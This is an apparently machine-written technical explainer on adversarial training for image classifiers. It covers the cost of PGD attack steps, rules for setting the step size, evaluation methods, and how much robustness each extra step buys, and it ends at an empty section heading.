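# Attack Steps in Adversarial Training: How Many, How Large, and What They Cost

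## What does adversarial training compute, and what does each attack step cost?

Adversarial training trains a machine-learning model, most often a neural network that classifies images, to resist inputs that someone has altered to fool it. Standard training adjusts the network's weights (its internal parameters) to lower the loss, a number that grows as the predictions get worse, on the original images. Adversarial training first alters each image to raise the loss, then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the altered image. Finding these alterations usually takes several gradient steps, each of which takes about as much computation as an ordinary training update, and accounts for most of the total computation.

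Altered inputs of this kind, called adversarial examples, can look identical to the originals to a person. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) showed this in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* with GoogLeNet, a network that sorts photographs into the categories of the ImageNet data set. They shifted the pixel values of a photograph of a panda up or down by 0.007, the smallest difference an 8-bit image can record on the scale GoogLeNet uses. The radiology overview *Convolutional neural networks* reprints both pictures and gives the network's confidence as 57.7% for "panda" on the original and 99.3% for "gibbon" on the altered one.

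Goodfellow and colleagues explained the effect as a sum of many small changes. Suppose a unit computes a weighted sum of n inputs. If an attacker moves each input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the sum grows by εmn, where m is the average absolute value of the weights. The total effect therefore grows with the number of inputs, even though no single input moves by more than ε. Even the small colour images in CIFAR-10, a standard benchmark, have 3,072 input values each (32 × 32 pixels in three colour channels).

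Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out. On MNIST, a data set of handwritten digits, the same researchers trained networks on images with random noise added, and these networks still misclassified 86.2% or 90.4% of attacked digits, depending on the noise. A network trained on adversarial examples misclassified 17.9%. Generating an adversarial example requires computing a gradient, while generating noise takes almost no compute, but the much lower error rate justifies the extra computation.

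### The objective and the attack

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote adversarial training as a single optimisation problem, now the standard formulation:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big]$$

Here θ is the weights, x an image drawn from the data distribution 𝒟, y its correct label, δ the perturbation and L the loss. The condition under the "max" limits the change in each pixel value to ε, the perturbation budget. The inner maximisation finds the perturbation within the budget that raises the current network's loss most, and the outer minimisation finds weights that keep the loss low under that perturbation. If the inner maximum is small for an image, no perturbation within the budget can make the network misclassify it.

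Nobody can compute that maximum exactly for a deep network, because the loss is a complicated function of δ with many separate peaks. Training therefore relies on an approximate search. The usual one is projected gradient descent with K steps, or PGD-K. (It climbs the loss, so "descent" refers to the negative of the loss.) Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast Is Better Than Free*, set it out line by line. For each batch of images:

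1. Draw a starting perturbation δ at random, each entry between −ε and ε.
2. Run x + δ forward through the network, compute the loss, and run backward to obtain the gradient of the loss with respect to every pixel value.
3. Keep only the sign of each entry of that gradient, and move the corresponding entry of δ by the attack step size α in that direction.
4. Clip δ back to the range from −ε to ε.
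5. Repeat lines 2 to 4 until the attack has taken K steps.
6. Compute the loss on the final x + δ, take its gradient with respect to the weights, and update the weights once.

Implementations also clip x + δ so that it remains a valid image, with pixel values between 0 and 1, as Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Training*, write into their definition of the allowed perturbations. Lines 3 and 4 together make one formula:

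$$\delta \leftarrow \mathrm{clip}_{[-\varepsilon,\,\varepsilon]}\big(\delta+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_{x} L(\theta,x+\delta,y))\big)$$

Suppose α = 2/255 and ε = 8/255, and one pixel value starts with a perturbation of +5/255. A positive gradient moves it to +7/255. A second positive gradient would take it to +9/255, but clipping returns it to +8/255. If the gradient then turns negative, the perturbation falls to +6/255. Before clipping, every pixel value moves by α at each step, whatever the size of its gradient. Mądry and colleagues used only the gradient's sign because this makes the step size simpler to set. The model's weights stay fixed until the attack ends, and are then updated with the perturbation held fixed. Ordinary PGD training then discards the perturbation δ and starts a new one the next time it uses the image.

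With K = 1, α = ε and a zero initial perturbation instead of a random one, PGD reduces to the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced. FGSM gives the exact worst perturbation when the loss is linear in the input. For a deep network it is an approximation, and PGD's additional steps let the attack correct its direction as the gradient changes.

Line 6 treats δ as a constant, although the worst perturbation would shift as the weights change. To justify this, Mądry and colleagues appealed to Danskin's theorem, which shows that, for a smooth loss, the weight gradient at the inner maximum gives a descent direction for the whole objective. Deep networks break the theorem's assumptions because some of their components are not smooth and PGD finds only an approximate maximum, so the support is empirical. The loss on adversarial examples fell steadily during the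 group's training runs, and when the group attacked single images from 100,000 random starting points, the final losses clustered tightly with no outliers.

### Counting passes

A convenient unit of computation is the pass, which is one forward and one backward computation through the whole network. Standard training takes one pass per weight update. PGD-K training takes K passes for the attack and one for the update, so Shafahi, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Training for Free!*, estimate that it takes roughly K + 1 times as much computation as standard training. Wong and colleagues give the factor as K, which leaves out the update. Including the update makes little difference at ten steps but doubles the estimate at one step, where Wong and colleagues also count two passes.

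The formula assumes that computing a gradient with respect to the input takes about as much computation as computing one with respect to the weights. Layer l multiplies the previous layer's output, h<sub>l−1</sub>, by a weight matrix W<sub>l</sub> and applies a simple function to the result. The backward pass starts from the loss and carries an error signal s<sub>l</sub> towards the input, multiplying by the transpose of each W<sub>l</sub> on the way. The gradient for the weights of layer l is the product of s<sub>l</sub> and h<sub>l−1</sub>. The gradient for the pixels is the error signal after it passes back through the first layer. Both gradients therefore require a full forward pass and an error signal that travels back through every layer.

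CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so training in batches of 128 takes 391 updates per epoch (one run through the data), or 78,200 updates over 200 epochs. Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) still use this batch size in *Robust Alignment*, and they train for 200 epochs in their comparison with the leading methods.

| Attack steps (K) | Passes per update | Passes in 200 epochs | Share spent on the attack |
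|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (standard training) | 1 | 78,200 | 0% |
| 1 | 2 | 156,400 | 50% |
| 2 | 3 | 234,600 | 67% |
| 7 | 8 | 625,600 | 88% |
| 10 | 11 | 860,200 | 91% |
| 16 | 17 | 1,329,400 | 94% |

Each additional attack step adds as much computation as a run of standard training. Total computation is also proportional to the number of epochs, so a shorter schedule can offset a longer attack. PGD-10 for 110 epochs, which Wang and colleagues use in most of their experiments, takes about 473,000 passes, fewer than PGD-7 for 200 epochs.

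The measured slowdown from adversarial training is somewhat less than K + 1. In the timings of Shafahi and colleagues, PGD-7 training took 6.9 times as long as standard training on CIFAR-10 and 6.4 times as long on CIFAR-100 (a version with 100 classes), against a predicted 8. PGD-2 took 2.5 times as long on CIFAR-100, against a predicted 3. This is partly because an attack step can skip the weight-gradient product, which in an ordinary layer needs about as many operations as the forward multiplication or the backward multiplication. Counting only these operations, an attack step takes two thirds as much computation as an update, and the ratio would be 5.7 at seven steps and 2.3 at two. The measured figures lie between the two estimates. Loading and preparing the images also lowers the ratio, because it happens once per batch however long the attack. Work that every pass needs, such as moving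 activations through memory, raises it back towards K + 1.

The number of passes also depends on the loss function. TRADES, a widely used variant of adversarial training, adds the ordinary loss on the clean image to a penalty for any difference between the network's predictions on the clean and adversarial images. Its weight update sends both images through the network, which brings the total to K + 2 passes, and its attack needs one more forward computation for the clean prediction. At K = 10 this is 12 passes instead of 11, or 9% more; at K = 1 it is 3 instead of 2, or 50% more. Cons-AT, another method that Wang and colleagues compare, attacks two differently cropped or flipped versions of each image, so it needs at least 2K + 2 passes. At ten steps that is 22, twice as many as standard adversarial training with the same number of steps.

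### Measuring the result

Researchers report two numbers for a trained model. Clean accuracy is the share of unperturbed test images that the model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it still classifies correctly when a specified attack perturbs them within a specified budget. An attack can fail on an image even when a harmful perturbation exists, so robust accuracy under any attack is an upper limit on accuracy against the worst case, and a stronger attack gives a tighter limit.

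For this reason, evaluation uses stronger attacks than training does. Mądry and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network with seven attack steps to 87.3% clean accuracy. Its accuracy was 50.0% under the seven-step attack used in training and 45.8% under a 20-step attack, PGD-20. The additional steps are also practical in evaluation because it happens once, on 10,000 test images. Wong and colleagues test with 50 steps from each of 10 random starts, or 500 passes per image. In batches of 128, that is about 39,500 passes, less than 5% of the passes in the PGD-10 training run in the table above.

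An attack's strength depends on more than its number of steps. The usual test is now AutoAttack, an ensemble of two versions of Auto-PGD and two other attacks, FAB and Square. Unlike plain PGD, Auto-PGD starts with a step size of 2ε, may halve it at preset checkpoints, and returns to the best point so far whenever it does. It also adds momentum, which carries over part of the previous step's movement (*Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification*, 2026). Square uses only the model's outputs, not its gradients. AutoAttack takes so much computation that *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) reports results without FAB and on a quarter of the CIFAR test images.

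The choice of attack can change which method looks best. Wang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18, a common mid-sized network, on CIFAR-10 with PGD-10 and with two variants, TRADES and MART, and attacked each model in several ways:

| Training method | Clean accuracy | PGD-10 | PGD-100 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain PGD training | 82.92% | 51.81% | 50.34% | 46.74% |
| TRADES | 79.67% | 52.14% | 51.88% | 47.62% |
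| MART | 77.93% | 53.61% | 52.83% | 46.70% |

MART's robust accuracy is 1.8 points higher than that of plain PGD training under PGD-10, but the lead disappears under AutoAttack. For plain PGD training, using ten times as many attack steps lowers accuracy by 1.5 points, and switching to AutoAttack lowers it by a further 3.6. *ExGrad* (2026) shows where most of that second drop occurs for a larger network. Its PGD-trained baseline has 53.41% accuracy under PGD-20, 52.69% under the version of Auto-PGD that uses the ordinary training loss, 49.15% under the version that pushes images towards particular wrong classes, and 49.12% under the full AutoAttack ensemble. In that comparison, changing the attack's loss function lowered accuracy far more than changing its step schedule.

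Weak evaluation hides gradient masking more completely than any other failure. A network masks its gradients when they stop pointing towards harmful perturbations that still exist, so PGD fails and the network appears robust. One symptom is that white-box attacks, in which the attacker can read the network's gradients, do worse than black-box attacks, in which the attacker cannot, even though the extra knowledge should help. The survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017) reports this for networks trained on FGSM examples. The PGD-trained network of Mądry and colleagues shows the expected order, with 50.0% accuracy under a direct seven-step attack and 64.2% when the attack came from a separately trained copy. Gradient-free attacks such as Square give another check. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) reports that FAB and Square found nothing on its models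 that Auto-PGD had missed, which is consistent with unmasked gradients.

Papers from 2026 largely agree on the training attack for CIFAR-10, which takes K = 10 steps of size α = 2/255 within a budget of ε = 8/255. Wang and colleagues, *ExGrad* and *Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training* (2026) all use these values, and the baselines in *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (2026) use ten steps within the same budget. On ImageNet, which is much larger, *Adaptive Causal Alignment* trains with two steps to save compute. In 2017, Mądry and colleagues used seven steps of 2/255 within 8/255 on CIFAR-10, so the convention there has since risen from eight passes per update to eleven, counting the pass for the weight update itself.

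## How should the attack's step size be set?

The step size α does not affect the number of passes, but it has to fit the number of attack steps K. Each step moves a pixel value by at most α, so K steps move it by at most Kα, the total step length. If Kα is too small, the attack ends before using up its budget, and if α is too large, the attack keeps overshooting the perturbation that would raise the loss most.

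### Reaching the edge of the budget

Take a single pixel value with a budget of ε = 8, in units of 1/255. The attack starts from a random perturbation, uniformly distributed between −8 and +8. Suppose the gradient for this pixel is positive at every step. The perturbation then rises by α each time until clipping stops it at +8, and it gets there only if it started within Kα of +8. The possible starts cover an interval of length 2ε, so the share of starts that reach the edge is

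$$\min\left(1,\ \frac{K\alpha}{2\varepsilon}\right)$$

Ten steps of size 2 have a total length of 20 and reach the edge from every start. Seven steps of size 2, which Mądry and colleagues used for CIFAR-10, total 14 and reach it from 87.5% of starts. Two steps of size 5 and four steps of size 2.5 both total 10, so they reach it from 62.5% of starts.

Pixels that fall short of the edge may still end close to it. When Kα is below 2ε, the average shortfall over all starts is (2ε − Kα)²/(4ε). At ε = 8, this is 0.125 for a total length of 14 and 1.125 for a total length of 10. For two steps of size 2, it is 4.5, which leaves an average perturbation of 3.5, less than half the budget. A model trained this way would face a much weaker attack than its nominal ε suggests. An attack that starts at the original image needs only Kα = ε to reach the edge, half the length that a random start requires.

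In practice, gradients change sign during an attack, so a pixel may not end at the edge even when Kα is large enough to reach it. In *Rethinking PGD Attack*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2023) attacked an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network with a carefully tuned step size and found 31.7% of pixels at the edge after one step, 74.5% after three and 86.9% after seven. If the signs flipped at random, a pixel's typical distance from its start would grow only with the square root of K. *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?* (2023) uses this random-walk model to choose α, because some standard step sizes had left its perturbations well short of the nominal budget.

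### Overshooting and cycling

Now suppose that the loss is highest when the same pixel's perturbation is +3, and that the attack starts at 0. With α = 8, the first step takes the perturbation to +8. The gradient there is negative, so the second step takes it back to 0. The perturbation keeps alternating between these two values and never gets closer than 3 to the peak. With α = 2, it moves to +2, then +4, then back to +2, and stays within 1 of the peak.

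The smallest step size that lets a K-step attack reach either edge of the allowed perturbation range from any starting point is 2ε/K. With ε = 8, this is 8 for two steps, 1.6 for ten and 1 for sixteen. An attack with more steps can therefore position each pixel more finely and still reach either edge.

Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025) found in *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* that cycles are common in long attacks and form at the edge of the budget. In their two-pixel example, the loss peaks just outside the budget. Clipping holds one pixel at its limit while the other jumps back and forth across the peak, so the attack alternates between two points. With a fixed step size and no momentum, the next perturbation depends only on the current one, so an attack that returns to an earlier perturbation keeps repeating the same sequence. They saw no cycles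 in the interior of the budget, and suspect this is because nearly all the volume of a high-dimensional box lies close to its boundary.

### Rules in use

Researchers usually trace the rule α = 2.5ε/K to Mądry and colleagues. It fixes the total step length at 2.5ε, more than enough to cross the whole budget. Many recent CIFAR-10 papers fix α at 2/255. *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (Gowal, Qin and colleagues, 2020) set α to the larger of 1.25ε/K and 0.007 when comparing different numbers of steps. For ε = 8/255, the table gives the step size under each rule, in units of 1/255, and the share of random starts that reach the edge if the gradient sign stays constant.

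| Attack steps (K) | 2.5ε/K | Fixed 2/255 | max(1.25ε/K, 0.007) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 (100%) | 2 (12.5%) | 10 (62.5%) |
| 2 | 10 (100%) | 2 (25%) | 5 (62.5%) |
| 4 | 5 (100%) | 2 (50%) | 2.5 (62.5%) |
| 8 | 2.5 (100%) | 2 (100%) | 1.79 (89%) |
| 10 | 2 (100%) | 2 (100%) | 1.79 (100%) |
| 16 | 1.25 (100%) | 2 (100%) | 1.79 (100%) |

At ten steps, the three rules give nearly the same step size, so the choice between them matters little in the usual CIFAR-10 setting. Below eight steps they differ a great deal. For a two-step attack, a fixed 2/255 is a poor choice, while 2.5ε/K gives steps larger than ε. At seven steps, 2.5ε/K gives 2.86/255, so Mądry and colleagues used a smaller step in their CIFAR-10 training than the rule named after them gives.

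The rule of Gowal and colleagues keeps the total length at 1.25ε for up to five steps. From six steps on, the step size stays at its floor of 0.007 (about 1.79/255), and the total length grows with K. It is 10/255 at four steps, 14.3/255 at eight and 17.9/255 at ten, so their accuracy figures for different K reflect greater total length as well as more steps. Their main text gives the ten-step baseline's step size as 2/255, but their appendix lists 0.007, about a tenth smaller, beside the same accuracy.

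### Signed steps and raw gradients

Signed steps suit a per-pixel budget because, when the loss is roughly linear over the step, they raise it the most, as in FGSM. Steps proportional to the raw gradient would barely move pixels with small gradients.

The drawback of signed steps is that they do not shrink near a peak. The sign of a number is the number divided by its absolute value, so a signed step of size α equals a raw-gradient step of size α/|g|, where g is the pixel's gradient. This raw-gradient step size grows as the attack approaches a peak and g falls towards zero. *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* (2025) makes this connection and notes that such a step size can prevent convergence even on convex problems. It proposes scaling the steps by accumulated past gradients, which turns the attack into AdaGrad, an established optimisation method.

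Yang and colleagues compared signed steps with two kinds of raw-gradient step. The plain version omits the sign operation and changes nothing else. After seven steps, it had moved only 59.1% of pixels to the edge, against 86.9% for signed steps. It was also a weaker attack, leaving the network with 44.54% robust accuracy against 43.19%. They attributed this to both small updates and clipping. Clipping after each step discards how strongly earlier gradients pushed a pixel past the edge. A pixel with many large positive gradients then moves inward after one small negative gradient, just like a pixel that barely reached the edge.

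Their alternative, raw gradient descent (RGD), keeps a second copy of the perturbation that may exceed the budget. Each step computes the gradient at a clipped version of this copy, then adds the raw gradient to the unclipped copy. The attack clips the result at the end. RGD needs no more passes than PGD, but its step size is very different. The group searched values from 1 to beyond 30,000 for raw gradients, against 0.2ε to 2ε for signed ones.

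### Results on attacks at test time

With seven steps, RGD lowered the same network's accuracy to 42.88%, about 0.3 points below signed PGD. On four other CIFAR-10 models, RGD's advantage ranged from 0.03 to 0.36 points at ε = 8/255 and from 0.3 to 0.8 points at ε = 16/255. It narrowed as the attacks grew from five to twenty steps. So at the usual budget of 8/255, a well-tuned signed attack loses very little by ignoring gradient sizes.

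A badly tuned step size can make an attack much weaker. *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026) reports that ten-step PGD was weaker than FGSM against classifiers for tabular cybersecurity data, although PGD is supposed to refine FGSM. The PGD attacks used α = 0.01, so ten steps could move a feature by at most 0.1, while FGSM used the whole budget in one step. PGD became steadily stronger as the step size grew, and it overtook FGSM at α = 0.05 and above.

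When an attack takes many steps, even small steps can cover enough distance, so the best step size depends on overshooting instead. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019), which introduced the FAB attack now in AutoAttack, compares step sizes from ε down to ε/75 over 150 steps on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Even the smallest steps add up to 2ε. For per-pixel budgets, ε/10 was best on average. For budgets that limit the overall Euclidean size of the perturbation, ε/4 was at or near the best.

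Many attacks vary the step size. According to *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2022), some cut it tenfold at two points during the attack, and others lower it smoothly from 2ε to 0. *WITCHcraft* (Chiang, Geiping and colleagues, 2019) drew step sizes at random and reported stronger attacks than ordinary PGD on CIFAR-10 and MNIST with the same amount of computation.

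Auto-PGD decides when to halve its step size by watching the loss. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, place the checkpoints of a 100-step attack at steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. The attack halves its step size at a checkpoint if either condition holds:

- Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last check raised the loss.
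- The attack did not halve the step size at the last check, and the highest loss so far has not improved since then.

An attack that halves its step size at every check reduces it from 2ε to ε/128. The large early steps explore the perturbation budget, and the small later steps refine the best point found so far. The schedule depends on the total number of steps, so a longer attack spends more steps exploring.

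Croce and Hein tested Auto-PGD, which adapts its step size, on 43 models against six fixed-step attacks, which combined three step sizes (ε/10, ε/4 and 2ε) with and without momentum. With the ordinary training loss, Auto-PGD beat the best of the six on 32 models. The models' average robust accuracy was 54.00% under Auto-PGD and 54.84% under the fixed attack that was most often the strongest, which used momentum and a step size of ε/4. Most of the models on which Auto-PGD did worse had masked gradients, and a step size of 2ε worked best on those. Replacing the ordinary loss with one that ignores the scale of the network's outputs lowered the average under Auto-PGD to 48.53%, a much bigger change than the adaptive step size produced.

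Doldo and colleagues later found the reverse ranking on most of their models. They ran fixed-step PGD for up to 500 steps with α = ε/4, and Auto-PGD with five restarts of 100 steps, both using the ordinary loss. Fixed-step PGD gave the lower robust accuracy on five of seven CIFAR models, by between 7 and 12 points on four of them. These gaps are hard to reconcile with Croce and Hein's results, which differed by less than a point on average and in the opposite direction. This suggests that something besides the step schedule differed between the runs. The evidence that a fixed step is adequate is firmer on ImageNet, where 1,000 steps at ε/4 came within one point of an ensemble of attacks that needs much more computation, on all but one model.

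Cycles also let an evaluation stop early, because once an attack repeats a perturbation, further steps cannot change the outcome. Doldo and colleagues store a short numerical fingerprint of each perturbation and stop attacking an image when a fingerprint recurs. With a limit of 1,000 steps per image, this removed between 42% and 92% of the steps on five ImageNet models and between 46% and 96% on three CIFAR-10 models. On CIFAR-100 it removed about 96% for two models but less than 2% for the other two, where attacks rarely repeated a perturbation within the limit.

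The group suggests that early stopping could also speed up adversarial training, but cycle detection alone would probably save little time there. Even on the four models where attacks cycled soonest, cycle detection took 33 to 40 steps to stop the attack on the median image that resisted it, while a training attack usually ends after ten.

### Results on training

The clearest evidence on how α affects training comes from two-step attacks. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) compares three versions of PGD-2 and evaluates the trained networks with 50 attack steps from each of ten starts. Training from random starts gave 45.06% robust accuracy with α = ε/2 and 48.07% with α = ε. Starting at the original image with α = ε/2 gave 48.43%. This pattern matches the one-pixel calculation. Two steps of ε/2 from a random start reach the edge only half the time and leave an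 average perturbation of three quarters of the budget, while two steps of ε always reach it. Two steps of ε/2 from the original image are exactly enough. The results are averages over five training runs, with standard deviations of about half a point. The three-point loss from using short steps after a random start is therefore well outside the noise, but the difference between the two better settings is within it.

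In *Blacksmith*, Salmani, Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues (2023) repeated the comparison on a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches. They trained a 12-layer model for 30 epochs with PGD-2 and attacked it with 30 steps from each of three starts. Each figure in the table is the average of three runs.

| Data set | ε (in 1/255) | Clean accuracy, α = ε/2 | Clean accuracy, α = ε | Robust accuracy, α = ε/2 | Robust accuracy, α = ε |
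|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8 | 89.99% | 86.33% | 43.51% | 42.47% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 87.80% | 84.40% | 35.90% | 33.30% |
| CIFAR-10 | 12 | 84.31% | 82.73% | 30.47% | 27.93% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8 | 68.68% | 62.87% | 23.39% | 22.67% |
| CIFAR-100 | 10 | 65.54% | 58.87% | 18.73% | 17.47% |
| CIFAR-100 | 12 | 62.71% | 55.97% | 15.50% | 13.90% |

In all six comparisons, the smaller step gave higher robust accuracy, by 0.7 to 2.6 points, and higher clean accuracy, by 1.6 to 6.7 points. If the attack starts at the original image, reach cannot explain this, because both step sizes allow the same end points. With α = ε/2 and ε = 8, a pixel moves to +4 or −4, and then either on to the edge of the budget or back to 0. With α = ε, it moves straight to the edge, and then either stays there or returns to 0. The attacks differ only in whether they compute the second gradient halfway to the edge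 or at the edge itself. The halfway gradient is plausibly a better guide to the loss across the whole budget. With a random start, the shorter reach of ε/2 can outweigh this advantage, as it did in the 2020 comparison.

Wong and colleagues found that, with a single-step attack, robust accuracy rose with the step size α up to 10/255. Larger steps either brought no further gain or made training prone to sudden collapse.

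Replacing signed steps with RGD produced much larger gains in training than in attacks, but the comparison has weak baselines. Yang and colleagues trained three kinds of CIFAR-10 network with five and ten steps, and RGD raised robust accuracy in every case, from 29.32% to 44.67% for a five-step ResNet and from 48.33% to 52.19% for a ten-step WideResNet (a wider version of the same design). Their ResNet trained with signed PGD-10 reached only 38.15% under a ten-step attack, whereas the ResNet-18 that Wang and colleagues trained with PGD-10 reached 51.81%. The networks are not identical, but a gap that large suggests that the signed baselines were poorly tuned. Yang and colleagues tested the trained models only with ten-step PGD, so the gains might shrink under stronger attacks.

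A September 2026 proposal would let the attack choose its own step size during training. Abdollahpoorrostam, Cuturi and colleagues (2026), in *Brenier Meets Adversarial Training*, remove the fixed budget and subtract a penalty from the loss instead, equal to λ times the squared distance between the altered image and the original. The attack climbs this penalised loss with raw gradients. For one-dimensional data, their theory gives a safe step size of 1/(L + 2λ), where L bounds how quickly the loss gradient can change. Nobody can compute a useful value of L for a deep network, so the group proposes estimating the curvature as the attack proceeds, with the Barzilai-Borwein rule. In its common form this sets the next step size to

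$$\eta=\left|\frac{s\cdot s}{s\cdot y}\right|$$

where s is the last change in the altered image and y is the resulting change in the gradient. Suppose the penalised loss for one pixel is −(z − 3)², which peaks at z = 3. At z = 0 the gradient is 6, and a trial step size of 0.1 moves z to 0.6, where the gradient is 4.8. Then s = 0.6 and y = −1.2, so the rule gives η = 0.5. The next step moves z by 0.5 × 4.8 = 2.4 and lands exactly on the peak.

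Most losses are not this regular, so the proposal adds a line search called Armijo backtracking. The attack accepts a step only if the objective rises by at least a set fraction of what the gradient predicts, and otherwise shrinks the step and tries again. The Barzilai-Borwein rule reuses gradients the attack already has, but each rejected step requires another forward computation, which is roughly half an attack step. *Line-search and Adaptive Step Sizes for Nonconvex-strongly-concave Minimax Optimization* (2026) proves that this kind of search always ends after finitely many trials when the inner objective has a single, well-curved peak. The penalised loss has that shape only when λ is very large, and Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues point out that such a strong penalty keeps the altered images too close to the originals to make the model robust.

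With a weaker penalty the loss has several peaks, and a better step size helps the attack climb the nearest peak but not find a higher one. In one of the group's two-dimensional examples, two nearby starting points led to different peaks after 8,000 very small steps. The group's main remedies are to run many ascents in parallel and reassign the results among images, or to train a second network to produce the perturbations. Its main experiments compare these whole methods with standard adversarial training, so they do not isolate the effect of the step-size rule.

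## How much robustness does each extra step buy?

The best single measurement comes from Gowal and colleagues. They trained a WRN-28-10, a 28-layer WideResNet with 36 million weights, on CIFAR-10 with 1, 2, 4, 8, 10 and 16 attack steps at ε = 8/255. Between runs they changed only the number of steps and the step size. They ran the experiment once on CIFAR-10 alone and once with 500,000 extra images from a large unlabelled collection, which they labelled using a separate classifier trained without attacks.

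| Attack steps (K) | Passes per update | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Clean accuracy, extra data | Robust accuracy, extra data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 70.31% | 33.48% | 76.64% | 41.79% |
| 2 | 3 | 87.84% | 47.75% | 92.34% | 53.93% |
| 4 | 5 | 87.98% | 47.91% | 91.80% | 55.49% |
| 8 | 9 | 86.32% | 50.05% | 90.99% | 57.93% |
| 10 | 11 | 84.85% | 50.80% | 90.93% | 58.41% |
| 16 | 17 | 85.90% | 51.31% | 90.73% | 58.87% |

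The robust accuracies come from a combination of Auto-PGD, run with two different losses, and MultiTargeted, which pushes each image towards each possible wrong class in turn. On two published models, this combination gave robust accuracies within 0.06 points of AutoAttack's, so weak evaluation is unlikely to explain the differences between rows.

Dividing each gain by the number of added passes shows what the extra computation buys:

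| Change in K | Compute multiplied by | Gain in robust accuracy | Gain per added pass | Gain, extra data | Gain per added pass, extra data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | 1.50 | 14.27 | 14.27 | 12.14 | 12.14 |
| 2 to 4 | 1.67 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 1.56 | 0.78 |
| 4 to 8 | 1.80 | 2.14 | 0.54 | 2.44 | 0.61 |
| 8 to 10 | 1.22 | 0.75 | 0.38 | 0.48 | 0.24 |
| 10 to 16 | 1.55 | 0.51 | 0.09 | 0.46 | 0.08 |

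Going from two steps to ten takes 3.7 times as much computation and adds 3.1 points of robustness, or 4.5 with the extra data. Going from ten to sixteen takes 1.55 times as much and adds about half a point. With the extra data, the gain per pass falls with each increase in steps. Without it, the gain per pass almost vanishes between two and four steps and then recovers, which suggests that something besides the step count changes between the rows.

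Longer attacks also reduce clean accuracy somewhat. With extra data, it falls steadily from 92.34% at two steps to 90.73% at sixteen. On CIFAR-10 alone, it drops by about two points over the same range, but the ten-step runs varied by 1.2 points, so the order of the last three rows is unreliable.

Gowal and colleagues describe their result in two ways, both compatible with a gain of half a point. In an appendix, they conclude that stronger attacks produce more robust models, with diminishing returns. In a footnote to the main text, they justify using ten steps by noting that more steps brought no significant improvement.

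### Weaknesses in the measurement

The ten-step row is an average over ten training runs, whose robust accuracies had a spread of 0.23 points. For every other row, the group trained two networks and reported the one that did better on a validation set. If validation always identified the better network, this would add about 0.13 points to those rows on average. The real advantage is probably smaller, because the validation set held only 1,024 images, which gives a sampling error of about 1.6 points, far more than the usual difference between two runs.

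If sixteen-step runs vary as much as ten-step runs do, the 0.51-point gain is about twice its standard error. The gain with extra data is almost the same size and has a similar margin of error, so the two results together suggest that a small real improvement is likely, though its exact size is uncertain. The 0.16-point gain from two to four steps is well within the noise, but the gain with extra data is 1.56 points, much larger than the noise.

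The single-step row is misleading for a different reason. Its clean accuracy of 70.31% is far below that of any other row, although training against a weaker attack normally reduces clean accuracy less. Single-step training is prone to catastrophic overfitting, a sudden collapse of robust accuracy. Gowal and colleagues kept the weights from the point in training with the best validation accuracy, so they may have kept a partly trained network from before such a collapse.

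Other groups have reached much higher robustness with a single step. In *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training*, Pang, Yang and colleagues (2020) trained a WRN-34-10 for 15 epochs with the single-step method of Wong and colleagues and reached 82.93% clean accuracy and 44.06% under AutoAttack. Their network is slightly larger, but the extra size added only 0.4 points in Gowal and colleagues' tests. With 44% as the single-step baseline, the second step adds roughly 4 points instead of 14.

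The step size also varies between rows. Under Gowal and colleagues' rule, the total step length grows between four and eight steps and again between eight and ten, so the gains at those two stages reflect both more steps and a longer total step length.

Two of the comparisons separate the effect of more steps from the effect of greater reach. Two and four steps have the same total length, and going from two to four raises robust accuracy by 0.16 points when the network trains on CIFAR-10 alone and by 1.56 points with extra data. With ten and sixteen steps, every pixel can reach either edge of its allowed range, and going from ten to sixteen adds 0.51 points on CIFAR-10 alone and 0.46 points with extra data. More steps at equal reach therefore help a little, and the amount depends on the data. The larger gain between four and eight steps may come mostly from greater reach, which a larger step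 size could have provided without extra passes.

The gain from four to eight steps is 2.59 points in the paper's text but 2.14 points when calculated from its table.

Comparisons between papers are even less reliable, because other settings can matter more than the step count. Pang and colleagues trained a WRN-34-10 with ten attack steps and changed only the weight decay, a penalty that shrinks the weights slightly at every update. AutoAttack accuracy was 46.43% with a weight decay of 0.0001 and 52.19% with 0.0005. This 5.8-point difference is larger than Gowal and colleagues' whole gain from increasing the steps from two to sixteen. Pang and colleagues' ResNet-18, also trained with ten steps, reached 48.51% under AutoAttack, 1.8 points more than the ResNet-18 that Wang, Ye and colleagues trained with the same attack in 2026.

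### Longer attacks on unbalanced data

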